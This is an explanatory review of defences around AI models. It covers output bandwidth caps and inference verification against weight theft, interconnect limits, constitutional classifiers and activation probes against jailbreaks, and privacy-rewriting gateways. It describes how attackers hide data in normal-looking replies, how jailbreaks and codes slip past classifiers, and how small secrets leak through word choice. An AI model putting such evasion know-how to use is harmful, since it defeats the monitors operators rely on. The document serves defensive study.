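*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* converts these ratios into the time needed to steal the weights, assuming a 1 TB model and 1 TB of replies a day. With a limit set at the level of normal traffic, an attacker could steal the weights in one day. Compressing replies to about a tenth of their size would allow a limit ten times lower, so the theft would take ten days. With brief rewriting, it would take about 20 days if all the traffic resembled the mathematics and coding tests.

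These are worst cases, in which the attacker uses the entire line. As a reader of the post pointed out, someone would notice if every request to a large AI company failed for 24 hours. An attacker who wants to stay hidden has to leave most of the capacity for customers, which slows the theft.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, explain why slowing the theft of model weights matters. If 10,000 compromised servers each send out a ten-thousandth of the weights, the theft may be over before anyone can react. If the theft takes days or weeks, a security team has time to find and stop it. If it takes years, the model may be obsolete by the time the thief has all of it.

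A limit can also apply only to suspicious traffic. Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, suggested using a language model to check how predictable outgoing text is, since raw weights look nothing like ordinary prose. If the company let through 100 MB of flagged text a day, a thief limited to that allowance would need 20,000 days to take 2 TB. The filter could therefore raise many false alarms without blocking customers' replies. However, a careful attacker may be able to hide data in ordinary-looking text, which would not count towards the allowance.

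Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, adopted limits on outbound traffic in May 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes these "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" as more experimental than the company's other new security measures. It reports that the limits helped indirectly, because setting them required Anthropic to find out how data left its systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

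Anthropic expected the main benefit to come "over time", as the limits became low enough to make it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected, even for an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems. Its description of the controls gives no rates, so outsiders cannot work out how long a theft would take. The security standard that the controls help meet also does not cover state attackers who target the company specifically or insiders with access to the systems that process the weights.

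There is little public evidence on whether the controls are still in place. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* and *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) both list them among Anthropic's defences. However, both cite the 2025 announcement, so neither independently confirms that the controls remain in force or that Anthropic has reached the lower rates it expected.

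### Running replies again to check them

Rinberg and colleagues proposed inference verification as a defence against data hidden in normal-looking replies. Inference means running a trained model. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called the seed. Anyone with the same model, prompt and seed can work out which token should have come next.

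In practice, the match is not perfect. Computers round numbers, and chips may add them in a different order from one run to the next, which occasionally changes the token. In the experiments, this noise left the next token uncertain at about 2% of positions.

The server that passes replies to customers logs every prompt, reply and seed. A separate verification server selects logged exchanges at random and feeds each prompt and reply through a trusted copy of the model. Because the reply already exists, the model can process all the tokens in parallel, which makes checking a reply several times faster than generating it. For each token, the verification server estimates how likely an untampered run with that seed would have been to produce it, and flags the token if the estimate is too low.

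To avoid being flagged, an attacker must choose among tokens that the verifier would accept. A position with one acceptable token can carry no hidden data, and a position with two can carry at most one bit. The check effectively reduces V in the formula n × log₂(V) from the size of the whole vocabulary to the much smaller number of acceptable tokens. If 2% of positions allow two tokens and the rest allow one, a reply can hide about 0.02 bits per token instead of 17.

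Rinberg and colleagues tested the check on four openly available models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations and replies of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they calculated that an undetected attacker could use less than 0.5% of the reply's capacity, which would make a theft at least 200 times slower. In the invented example, the theft would take more than 60 years instead of 116 days, or about four years if the thief first compressed the weights by a factor of 16.

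The paper reports a false-positive rate below 1% for this result in its abstract, but 0.01% in its list of contributions. For a billion honest tokens, the first rate would mean fewer than 10 million false flags and the second about 100,000.

The guarantee also depends on several assumptions. The attacker may control the users' prompts and everything the main server sends, but not the verification server or the logs, and cannot predict which replies the verifier will check. Every reply must answer a logged prompt, and data must not leave by any other route, such as the timing of messages or a stolen disk. A company therefore needs to keep the verification server much more secure than its main servers, which is easier because the verification server does not have to answer customers quickly.

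A verifier that flags individual tokens still needs a rule for when to raise an alarm. If it wrongly flags 0.01% of honest tokens, 250 honest replies of 500 tokens each will contain about 12 false flags. Raising an alarm at the first flag would therefore soon cause a false alarm, yet a patient attacker may never produce a token that is suspicious enough by itself.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, add up weak evidence across replies instead. They first measure how often honest replies contain tokens that differ from the verifier's, and how hard each difference is to explain as rounding noise. The monitor then keeps a running score that starts at 1. Suppose that at most 20% of honest replies contain a certain kind of mismatch. The monitor could triple the score after a reply that has one and halve it after a reply that does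 not. On honest traffic the score has no tendency to grow, because

0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1

A theorem by the mathematician Jean Ville shows that such a score has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200, however long the monitoring lasts. The monitor averages seven of these scores, each for a different size of mismatch, and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. The chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 1%, which includes 0.5% for errors in measuring the honest rates.

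Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor on four models by drawing 1,000 streams of 250 replies for each setting. When the attacker did not know the seed, the monitor caught all of the attacker's streams, typically after 6 to 14 replies. It raised no alarms on honest streams.

Attackers who knew the seed could make their changes look more like ordinary noise. The monitor caught every such stream from Qwen3-32B when the attacker hid about 0.026 bits per token, but only 5.6% at 0.010 bits. It caught none from Qwen3-30B-A3B, even at 0.030 bits. That model's honest replies differed from the verifier's about three times as often as Qwen3-32B's did, which made the attacker's changes harder to detect.

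Even the undetected attacks would be too slow to steal a large model. A line limited to 0.1 MB per second carries about 25,000 tokens of plain text per second, so 0.03 hidden bits per token gives about 94 bytes of hidden data per second. Stealing 1 TB at that rate would take more than 300 years.

In the same tests, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues set the earlier method to raise an alarm at the first token in its most serious category. It raised an alarm on at least 98% of honest streams and missed every attack without the seed. These results do not refute the method, because Rinberg and colleagues had not specified when to raise an alarm, and their main result limits how much an attacker can hide. The new guarantee holds only if the prompts, model and software stay like those used to measure the honest rates. If customers start asking different kinds of questions, the company may have to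 measure those rates again.

### Limits on traffic between chips

Counting may also help to verify agreements about AI. A government or company might promise to use its chips only to serve existing models, not to train new ones. Training a large model on many chips requires constant communication between machines, because copies of the model have to combine the updates they compute from separate batches of data. Copies that only answer questions can run independently. A cap on traffic between machines, called an interconnect limit, could therefore block large-scale training while leaving the service running.

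Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a small prototype with two machines and four graphics chips. In one comparison, the machines exchanged about 1 gigabyte a second during training, 100,000 times the roughly 10 kilobytes a second they exchanged when answering questions. Sarbakysh and Moskvin proposed a limit of 1 megabyte a second. Image generation peaked at about 0.7 megabytes a second, but loading a model onto the chips exceeded the limit, so a real system would need an exception for loading.

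They also tried to evade the limit with DiLoCo, a training method in which machines exchange updates only occasionally. It cut total traffic from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB, but each exchange still produced a burst of 150 to 200 MB a second, which the monitor detected. Better methods of this kind, or training that adjusts only a small share of the weights, might stay below the limit.

An interconnect limit uses only metadata (the amount and rate of traffic), so it works on encrypted data and reveals little about customers or trade secrets. It cannot show which model is running, but network taps can because they copy the traffic itself. An inspector could log the tokens going into and out of a machine and rerun the work on other chips, much as in inference verification. However, the inspector then handles the content of the traffic, which the company may not want to reveal.

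The prototype's monitor ran on the inspected party's own equipment, so that party could easily have falsified the readings. Counting bytes is simple, but both sides have to trust the counter and know that no other cable is in use.

### When the target is too small

A limit on outbound data does not stop someone from misusing a model where it is. Greenblatt noted that attackers could break into a data centre and run the model there without taking the weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a simpler case of unauthorised use. A few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. One of the models, Mythos Preview, was exposed for about two weeks without the classifiers that block dangerous biological content. Nobody took any weights, so an outbound limit would not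 have stopped the misuse. Such a limit would also not stop a rival from training its own model on the answers, because those are ordinary replies.

Even against theft, the method works only if the stolen file is large compared with normal traffic. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes, and many companies run smaller models. Others add private weights, called an adapter, to a public model. The adapter may be the only part worth stealing, and *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* gives 100 megabytes as a plausible size. If the company's normal traffic is 1 gigabyte a day, a thief could copy the adapter in 2.4 hours without exceeding a limit set at that level.

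The same arithmetic with the two rates from the invented example gives these times:

| What the thief takes | Size | At 10 MB a second | At 0.1 MB a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 1 TB | 28 hours | 116 days |
| Small model | 16 gigabytes | 27 minutes | 44 hours |
| Adapter | 100 MB | 10 seconds | 17 minutes |
| One-page research insight | 3 kilobytes | 0.0003 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| Encryption key | 16 bytes | 0.0000016 seconds | 0.00016 seconds |

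A page explaining a cheaper way to train models could be worth a great deal to a competitor, and a key could open the store where the company keeps its weights. Inference verification does not prevent such small leaks, as Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge. At 0.03 hidden bits a token, a 128-bit key fits into about 4,300 tokens, or fewer than 30 replies of the bank assistant's length. Lowering the bandwidth limit does not help either, because the company would have to slow its line to about one byte an hour to delay the page for 116 days.

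## Classifiers that block dangerous instructions

A limit on outbound data cannot stop a page of dangerous instructions, because it is as small as a page of research notes. A token cap has the same problem, since harmful and harmless text come in the same lengths. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that replies averaged about 607 tokens in a sample of 1,000 exchanges from Anthropic's chat service. A reply that long could explain how vaccines work or describe one stage in making a weapon. A cap of 600 tokens would cut off many ordinary answers but still let through the first 600 tokens of every dangerous one, and the user could ask for the rest in the next message.

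A filter has to judge the meaning of the text to tell the two apart. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which the paper introduced, are language models trained to recognise help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They run alongside the main model and back up its training to refuse. They are mainly meant to stop jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get around its safeguards, and especially universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field.

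### From written rules to a trained classifier

The developers start with a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about how people may use the model. The version that Anthropic deployed in May 2025 divides uses into three groups: prohibited, potentially acceptable but relevant to weapons, and clearly permitted. An earlier version for chemistry prohibits help with acquiring or producing restricted chemicals, and permits topics such as cleaning products, cooking and school laboratory work. Sharma and colleagues consider the permitted list essential for limiting needless refusals. Without it, a classifier might learn to flag chemistry in general.

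Next, a language model that hasn't been trained to refuse writes questions and answers for each category. A second model removes any refusals. The developers then make more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and by adding known kinds of jailbreak, and they mix in ordinary harmless text. If a new danger appears, they can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting to collect real conversations about it.

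The 2025 system trains two classifiers on these examples. The input classifier reads the user's prompt. The output classifier reads the reply as the model writes it, and after each token it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the reply. Training minimises this quantity:

loss = λ × L_text + Σ L(y, p_t)

Here y is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one, p_t is the estimate after t tokens, and L grows as p_t moves away from y. The sum runs over every position in the reply. L_text is the ordinary error in predicting the next token, and λ sets its weight.

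The system cannot take back a decision to stop, so the highest estimate so far matters more than the latest one. During training, Sharma and colleagues therefore gradually replace the estimate at each position, p_t, with its running maximum. A brief false alarm early in a harmless reply then adds to the loss at every later position.

A classifier can classify a complete reply correctly and still act too late when the reply is streamed. Sharma and colleagues tested this on 10,000 replies to attempted jailbreaks. They took each reply that the output classifier blocked and cut it off where the classifier would have stopped the stream. A language model graded the fragments and rated 117 as already harmful, or 1.17% of all the attempts. In a separate trial, a software fault delivered up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply, which made it seem that one tester had found a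 universal jailbreak.

### Block rates and refusals in 2025

Sharma and colleagues first invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. They offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours and submitted 113 reports. No jailbreak got the model to answer all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gave. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a commercial service.

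An improved version, trained to block chemical weapons information, blocked over 95% of attempted jailbreaks of kinds it had not been trained on. Without classifiers, the model blocked 14%. On 5,000 ordinary conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, though the increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

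Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says that in a public challenge on a related system, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions and four completed all eight. By Anthropic's estimate, each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. The answers that passed usually contained less detail than an unguarded model's, partly because participants moved on as soon as they reached the passing score. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that participants in a bounty programme found one universal jailbreak.

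Anthropic first used the classifiers in this way on Claude Opus 4, initially only to block help with biological weapons. In tests before the release, the classifiers blocked 99.7% of 10,000 disguised versions of 25 harmful biology questions. They also blocked 64.6% of the questions in one public set on hazardous knowledge and 72.3% in another on virology. It is hard to tell how many of the unblocked questions in those two sets were misses, because both sets leave out the most dangerous material and Anthropic did not intend to block everything in them.

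### Why the number of exchanges matters

The 2025 deployment targeted sustained help because Anthropic assumed that someone with basic scientific training would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months to make such a weapon. Anthropic did not design the classifiers to withhold single, commonly available facts, although they often do. The amount of useful help a person collects over a whole project therefore matters even to a filter that reads for meaning. A token count would not measure this, since a short reply that solves the hardest step may help more than a long one.

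A simple model by Sharma and colleagues shows why longer projects are easier to obstruct. Suppose that a project has several steps and fails if any step fails. With full help from an unguarded model, each step succeeds 95% of the time. With the classifiers in place, the attacker gets full help on 60% of steps and partial help on the other 40%, where the chance of success is only 50%. The average chance per step is then

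0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

If the steps are independent, the average chance of completing the project is this number multiplied by itself once for each step:

| Steps | Without classifiers | With classifiers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 77% | 1.2 times |
| 10 | 60% | 7.3% | 8 times |
| 50 | 7.7% | 0.0002% | about 36,000 times |

Sharma and colleagues report the median of simulated projects instead of the average, and estimate a reduction of about 100,000 times for 50 steps. They chose the 60% figure from the results of their most successful attacker and present the model only as an illustration. Real steps differ in difficulty, and a person who notices a mistake can ask again, so the true reduction for a long project could be much smaller. The first row shows that the same classifiers barely reduce the danger if one answer is enough. Anthropic accepts that its protection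 is weaker against threats that need little guidance, and that someone might quickly obtain a usable plan and carry it out later without the AI model.

A long project also gives Anthropic time to notice it. The company runs slower and more powerful classifiers on stored conversations, within limits set by its privacy and data retention rules. This offline monitoring can find jailbreaks that the real-time classifiers missed, and it shows how often those classifiers block harmless requests, but it cannot stop a reply that the user has already read.

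When Anthropic discovers a new jailbreak, it can use a language model to write many variations of it for a classifier to train on. Anthropic tried this on about 16,000 prompts from earlier attacks, using the older half to prepare the classifier for the newer half. The share of successful attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Training took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation one to two hours, though deploying the new classifier could take days. On one set of advanced biology questions, the false positive rate rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

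Anthropic expected that an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most 10–20% of days. Even at 10%, someone with a three-month project would have access on about nine days, so the safeguard relies on such a project needing steadier help than that.

The reply alone doesn't show whether someone asking about a lethal dose is a doctor or a poisoner, so Anthropic lets organisations it has vetted use the model without some of the real-time blocking and continues to monitor their use.

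### Reading the question with the answer

A classifier that sees only the reply can miss a meaning that depends on the question. "The second one", for instance, could answer many different questions. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the two separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the conversation that led to it. The exchange classifier needed 50% more computation than the two it replaced, so they looked for ways to use it less often.

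Their first solution was a cascade, the two-step check from the earlier false-alarm example. A classifier that needs less compute checks all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a better one.

The final version replaces the cheap classifier with a linear probe, which uses the main model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes each token. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

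p_t = σ(w · a_t + b)

Here, a_t is the list of activations at token t, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ turns any number into a number between 0 and 1. The main model already computes the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

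A harmful exchange often begins with harmless sentences. Because the training label covers the whole exchange, the probe would learn to treat those sentences as signs of harm, a problem the 2025 method did not solve. Cunningham and colleagues give most of the weight in training to the positions where the probe's harm scores are highest. The probe then receives little penalty for rating the opening of a harmful exchange as harmless, but a large one for a high score anywhere in a harmless exchange. The researchers also average the scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word doesn't trigger an alarm.

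In a December 2025 trial on real conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier. For those exchanges, the system combined the two scores, weighting the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. The combination works well because the two make different mistakes. Their scores on attempted jailbreaks agreed less closely than those of two ordinary classifiers.

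| System | Computing cost, relative to earlier system | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

If the earlier system in this comparison added about 23.7% to the cost of running the model, the figure measured in 2025, the new one adds less than 1%. The new design explains less of the fall in refusals than the comparison of 0.38% with 0.05% suggests, because the earlier design had a refusal rate of only 0.073% when Cunningham and colleagues measured it again. Even at a rate of 0.05%, at least 98% of refusals are mistakes if harmful exchanges are as rare as in that false-alarm example.

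The evidence for better protection is weaker, because serious vulnerabilities were rare in every system. Attackers found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the earlier system and one in 198,000 attempts on the final one, after an estimated 1,736 hours of work. At the earlier rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The groups of attackers also faced somewhat different questions and rewards. No one in the final trial found a jailbreak that made the model answer all eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, but needed automated tools and a great deal of effort.

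An attacker who evades the classifiers may also get worse answers. Cunningham and colleagues applied two disguises from successful attacks to a test of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without a disguise, 49% with one disguise, and 32.3% with the other. The gap between the two disguises suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

### Setting an alarm for an unfinished reply

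A monitor that checks a reply repeatedly has many chances to raise a false alarm, so a long harmless reply may cross a threshold that was set by testing single scores. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, set the threshold on whole conversations instead.

Their monitor relies on a separate model, the verifier, to estimate after each step how likely the output is to be safe. It raises an alarm the first time this estimate falls below a fixed threshold. To choose the threshold, the operator runs the verifier on n conversations known to be harmless and counts the number k in which the estimate ever falls below a proposed value. The operator then picks the highest threshold for which

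(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the false-positive rate that the operator will accept. With 999 harmless conversations and a limit of 5%, the threshold can be high enough to flag 49 of them. The average false-positive rate on new conversations will then be at most 5%, provided that they resemble the ones used to set the threshold. A stricter version of the method allows for an unlucky sample, at the price of a more cautious threshold.

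Schirmer and colleagues tested the monitor on two collections of harmful and harmless exchanges. Calibration kept false alarms within the chosen limits on both, but the share of harmful exchanges caught depended on how well the verifier recognised harm. On FineHarm, which contains single questions and answers, they used a small model trained to detect harm token by token, and the monitor caught nearly all the harmful exchanges. On Anthropic's collection of longer conversations between attackers and a model, they used Llama Guard, and the monitor caught less than 80%.

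Another experiment replaced the verifier with a measure of information to catch wrong mathematical solutions by Mistral-7B. Less probable tokens carry more bits, so the monitor could look for the most surprising token in each step with very little computation. With a false-positive rate of around 30%, it caught about half of the wrong solutions. A verifier trained to check mathematical reasoning caught over 90%.

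### Reading the model's internal state

Activations could be useful to a monitor if they reveal that a request is harmful even when the model is about to comply. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar tested this on 15 open models with up to 32 billion parameters in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (October 2026). They built 38 "readers", simple classifiers that take a model's activations either at the end of the user's request or just before the reply begins.

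The test contained 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless requests, most of them reworded to give a misleading first impression. One harmless request, for example, asked for a plan to "assassinate procrastination". The typical model refused 32% of the harmful requests and 4.5% of the harmless ones. Mishra and colleagues set each reader's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless requests as the model had refused, then compared how many harmful ones it caught:

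| Method | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 32% |
| Latent Guard, a published reader, at the end of the request | 23% |
| Linear probe at the end of the request | 32% |
| Small neural network at the end of the request | 36% |
| Word-frequency classifier that sees only the text | 24% |
| Neural network that sees only the text | 35% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier | 40% |
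| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 44% |

The reader with the 36% result clearly did better than the refusals in two models and clearly worse in two others, so its gain is not dependable. The 44% result looks more promising, but Mishra and colleagues argue that the reader was mostly detecting the model's decision to refuse.

To show this, they looked at requests that one model refused and another answered. A reader that measures the harmfulness of a request should give it much the same score in both models, while one that measures the decision to refuse should score it higher in the model that refused. Their statistic for this difference is 0 for a score shared by all models and about 0.49 for the model's own probability of opening with a refusal. Latent Guard scored 0.42 just before the reply. Of the 38 readers, all that scored at least 0.25 beat the refusals, and none that scored 0.18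 or less clearly did. A reader that measures the decision to refuse cannot be an independent check, because it is least likely to flag a request when the model is fully willing to answer.

Part of the gain also came from how the researchers counted refusals. They searched replies for standard refusal phrases, which missed refusals worded differently. In a check of 135 replies to harmful requests that this method had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Better counting would raise the 32% and shrink the gain from the readers.

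These results mean that a probe's success on requests the model would have refused anyway is weak evidence of its value as a safeguard. They do not show that Anthropic's probe fails, because they concern simple probes at two positions before the model has written anything. Anthropic's probe covers every layer of the model, follows the reply as it develops and passes suspicious cases to a separate classifier.

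### Why text alone cannot give a guarantee

All these classifiers make mistakes, and better training can reduce them. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) proved that training cannot remove them all if a filter sees only the output and the recipient may have an unknown way to decode it, a situation in which the filter must allow either everything or nothing.

The theorem assumes that the model can apply any reversible code a user describes. It also assumes that a coded version of a forbidden text is forbidden if the recipient can decode it, since the recipient ends up with the same information.

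Suppose a filter permits outputs A and B but forbids C and D. A code can turn C into A and D into B, and the filter cannot distinguish an ordinary A from a C sent in code. If the recipient may know the code, the second assumption requires the filter to forbid A, which contradicts the supposition that A is permitted. The same argument works for longer lists, because some permitted texts can always be paired with an equal number of forbidden ones. The only rules that avoid this contradiction are to permit every text or to forbid every text.

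The proof assumes that a filter must block any text that could be in code. An operator willing to accept some risk can instead estimate how likely a bread recipe is to conceal something else, and let it through if the chance is low enough. The theorem therefore rules out a perfect guarantee, but it does not establish how often a real filter will fail.

Glukhov and colleagues also note that real models may not satisfy the first assumption, because they make errors when following complicated instructions, although tools such as a code interpreter can help them avoid these. An attacker usually does not know exactly which texts the filter permits, and so needs a code that works without that knowledge. The loss of accuracy that Cunningham and colleagues measured in Claude Opus 4 suggests that disguises can impair even a capable model's performance.

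The theorem does not cover an exchange classifier when the user describes the code in the conversation, because the classifier's input then includes the description. There is still no guarantee, because the instructions for a code can be a computer program, and the classifier would have to be able to judge every possible program. The proof that no algorithm can do this applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, but checking programs is hard on real computers too.

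One way to regain certainty is to let the model send only replies from a list that people have approved in advance. Software can check exactly whether a reply is on the list. However, the model can then no longer answer questions that nobody foresaw when the list was written. This may be acceptable for a bank assistant that mainly directs customers to the right form, but it would defeat the purpose of a general chat assistant.

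Even if a model can only send replies from an approved list, its choice of reply can carry information. If the list has 1,000 replies, each one can convey up to about 10 bits to someone who knows what the replies stand for, so 13 are enough to send a 128-bit encryption key.

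## Secrets and private facts that fit in a few bits

A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, so it holds 13.3 bits. Two replies from an approved list of 1,000 can convey it. In free text a single token is enough, because a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries up to 16.6 bits. Many private facts take even fewer bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a customer is pregnant or whether a company is about to run out of money, holds at most one bit. A length limit is therefore even less effective at protecting such facts than at protecting encryption keys.

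Operators therefore have to examine the text itself, although some secrets affect a reply that neither states nor describes them.

### Patterns against inference

Companies want to keep secrets out of prompts as well as replies, because a prompt sent to an outside provider leaves the company's control. In both cases, a filter has to detect what a text reveals. In *Operationalizing the Motivated Intruder*, Grötzner and Tippe tested a gateway that rewrites employees' prompts before they reach an outside model.

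The gateway gives a language model a codebook of definitions drawn from European data protection law and a German law on trade secrets. The model has to reason like a "motivated intruder", a competent person who has access to the internet, public records and AI tools and wants to work out whom or what a text describes. For example, a university, an unusual grade and a particular scholarship may each be harmless but together fit only one graduate. If the model estimates that a description fits fewer than five real people or organisations, it has to change the prompt. It can delete details that aren't needed to answer the question, invent a substitute name, use a broader term (such as "a leading UK university" for Oxford) or, as a last resort, black out the text.

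Grötzner and Tippe compared the gateway with Microsoft Presidio, a common tool that combines text patterns with a trained component that recognises names. The test set consisted of 75 prompts from public collections, 25 with many invented personal details and trade secrets, and 27 difficult cases such as long requests for career advice, for a total of 127.

| Sensitive information | Removed by Presidio | Removed by the gateway |
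|---|---|---|
| Personal data stated outright | 52.6% | 100% |
| Trade secrets stated outright | 28.8% | 97.6% |
| Trade secrets that follow from context | 3.1% | 89.9% |

Presidio ran with its default settings. A company could add its project names to the tool's list. That would raise the 28.8% but help little with secrets that no single name reveals.

The 89.9% is less exact than it looks. Gemini 2.5 Pro both rewrote the prompts and did the automated scoring, although a human expert also labelled every prompt. On the original prompts, the model and the expert agreed only moderately about which ones contained trade secrets that could be inferred from context (0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Still, such disagreements probably can't explain a gap of 87 percentage points.

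In their abstract, Grötzner and Tippe report a correlation of 0.985 between the gateway's success and the amount of reasoning text the model wrote. However, that figure comes from comparing the amount of reasoning with the time each prompt took. A model that writes more takes longer, so the correlation is not evidence that more reasoning improves privacy. The model wrote about twice as much reasoning for the 27 difficult prompts as for the others, yet it removed only 81.6% of the personal data in them.

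Three small Gemma models, with at most 12 billion parameters, scored close to zero on the same agreement scale when they had to find health data and other specially protected facts implied by context. This is better evidence that the task requires a capable model. That requirement is a practical obstacle because the gateway has to run inside the company's own network. Sending the prompt to Gemini for cleaning would already disclose it, and Grötzner and Tippe used Gemini only as a stand-in for a strong local model. The gateway took 14 seconds per prompt on average, compared with 0.03 seconds for Presidio.

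Both methods also damaged some prompts. Human reviewers found that the outside model's answer lost critical information in 18% of cases with the gateway and 22% with Presidio. Presidio made a question about the Mongol invasions unanswerable by blanking out "Russians". In another prompt, the gateway hid the name of a photo editing program by replacing it with an invented one. It kept the error code, but the answer also depended on the program's name, so the outside model could give only generic advice.

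Invented substitutes can also mislead people. In *Sanitization or Deception?*, Paudel, Mandal and colleagues argue that a fall in correct guesses about a user does not by itself show that rewriting protects privacy. For example, a user who announces the birth of a first baby is probably 25 to 30. Omitting that the baby is the first makes a wider range of ages plausible. But if the rewrite mentions a child born during the user's mid-term exams, a reader may confidently conclude that the user is about 20. Both versions hide the true age, but the second could lead an advertiser or employer to act on a false one. The researchers therefore measure a reader's accuracy and confidence separately, and they found that current models' rewrites sometimes deceive readers in this way.

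### What counts as a leak

A filter's success rate also depends on what its designers count as a leak. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Semantic Sensitive Information in LLMs' Outputs*, distinguish structured sensitive information, such as an email address, from semantic sensitive information, which takes a whole statement to express. The statement may reveal a personal attribute such as religion, damage a reputation, or spread a dangerous falsehood, such as the claim that disinfectants cure COVID-19. These statements have no fixed form that a pattern filter could match.

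Zhang and colleagues turned news items from three fact-checking websites into 10,830 short questions asking why somebody did something. In 2024, they tested 25 models on a representative sample of 1,000 questions. The share of replies containing semantic sensitive information ranged from 25% for Claude 3 Haiku to 84% for Llama 2 7B. GPT-4o labelled the replies, and its labels for whether such information was present matched human labels about 95% of the time.

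These rates do not measure how often models disclose secrets. One example is the statement that Taylor Swift has openly supported Democratic candidates, which was public knowledge. Repeating it hardly changes what most readers believe, so a leakage measure based on belief would score it close to zero. However, a customer's four-digit code would fall outside the benchmark's definition because it is structured information.

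*Beyond Refusal* (Suleymanov, Rajabov and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three categories to test a method that rewrites replies. One model looks for semantic sensitive information in a draft and explains what is wrong, then another edits the draft. They repeat this until the first model finds nothing more or the process reaches a set limit. Across 13 models, the average share of replies with a leak fell from 78% to 51%, a relative reduction of 34.6%.

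Safety instructions in the prompt accounted for most of the improvement, lowering the share to 55% without any rewriting. The average score for relevance, correctness and completeness fell from 6.04 out of 10 to 5.55 with the instructions alone and to 5.45 with rewriting.

A "leak" in these results can be a reply that discloses nothing private. For example, a model leaks if it is asked why New York City uses unsafe pesticides and accepts the false premise. Two safety classifiers, Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, did badly in the same tests, with average F1 scores of 0.01 and 0.17. A classifier scores 1 only if it finds every case and raises no false alarms. The definition of a leak may partly explain the low scores. Llama Guard's developers, for example, trained it on a different list of hazards.

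The edits also show that a reply's length is a poor guide to its safety. GPT-5's replies grew by 110 characters on average because the model added corrections and context. Smaller models tended to delete text or refuse.

### Stories coloured by a hidden word

A secret can influence a model's choices even when the model never mentions it. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, such as "violin" or "patience", and told them not to mention or hint at it. The models then wrote a short story on any subject. The word never appeared in a story, so a pattern filter searching for it would have passed all of them.

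A story's subject matter often hinted at the secret word. When the secret was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. Holtzman and West measured this effect by showing a guesser, usually the model that had written the stories, two stories with different secrets and asking which story went with a given word. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

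| Text | Average length | Llama 4 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 450 words | 79% | 78% | 78% | 70% | 42% |
| Long joke | 450 words | 57% | 60% | 70% | 72% | 43% |
| Essay | 380 words | 71% | 53% | 51% | 45% | 50% |
| Short joke | 12 words | 50% | 46% | 55% | 50% | 50% |

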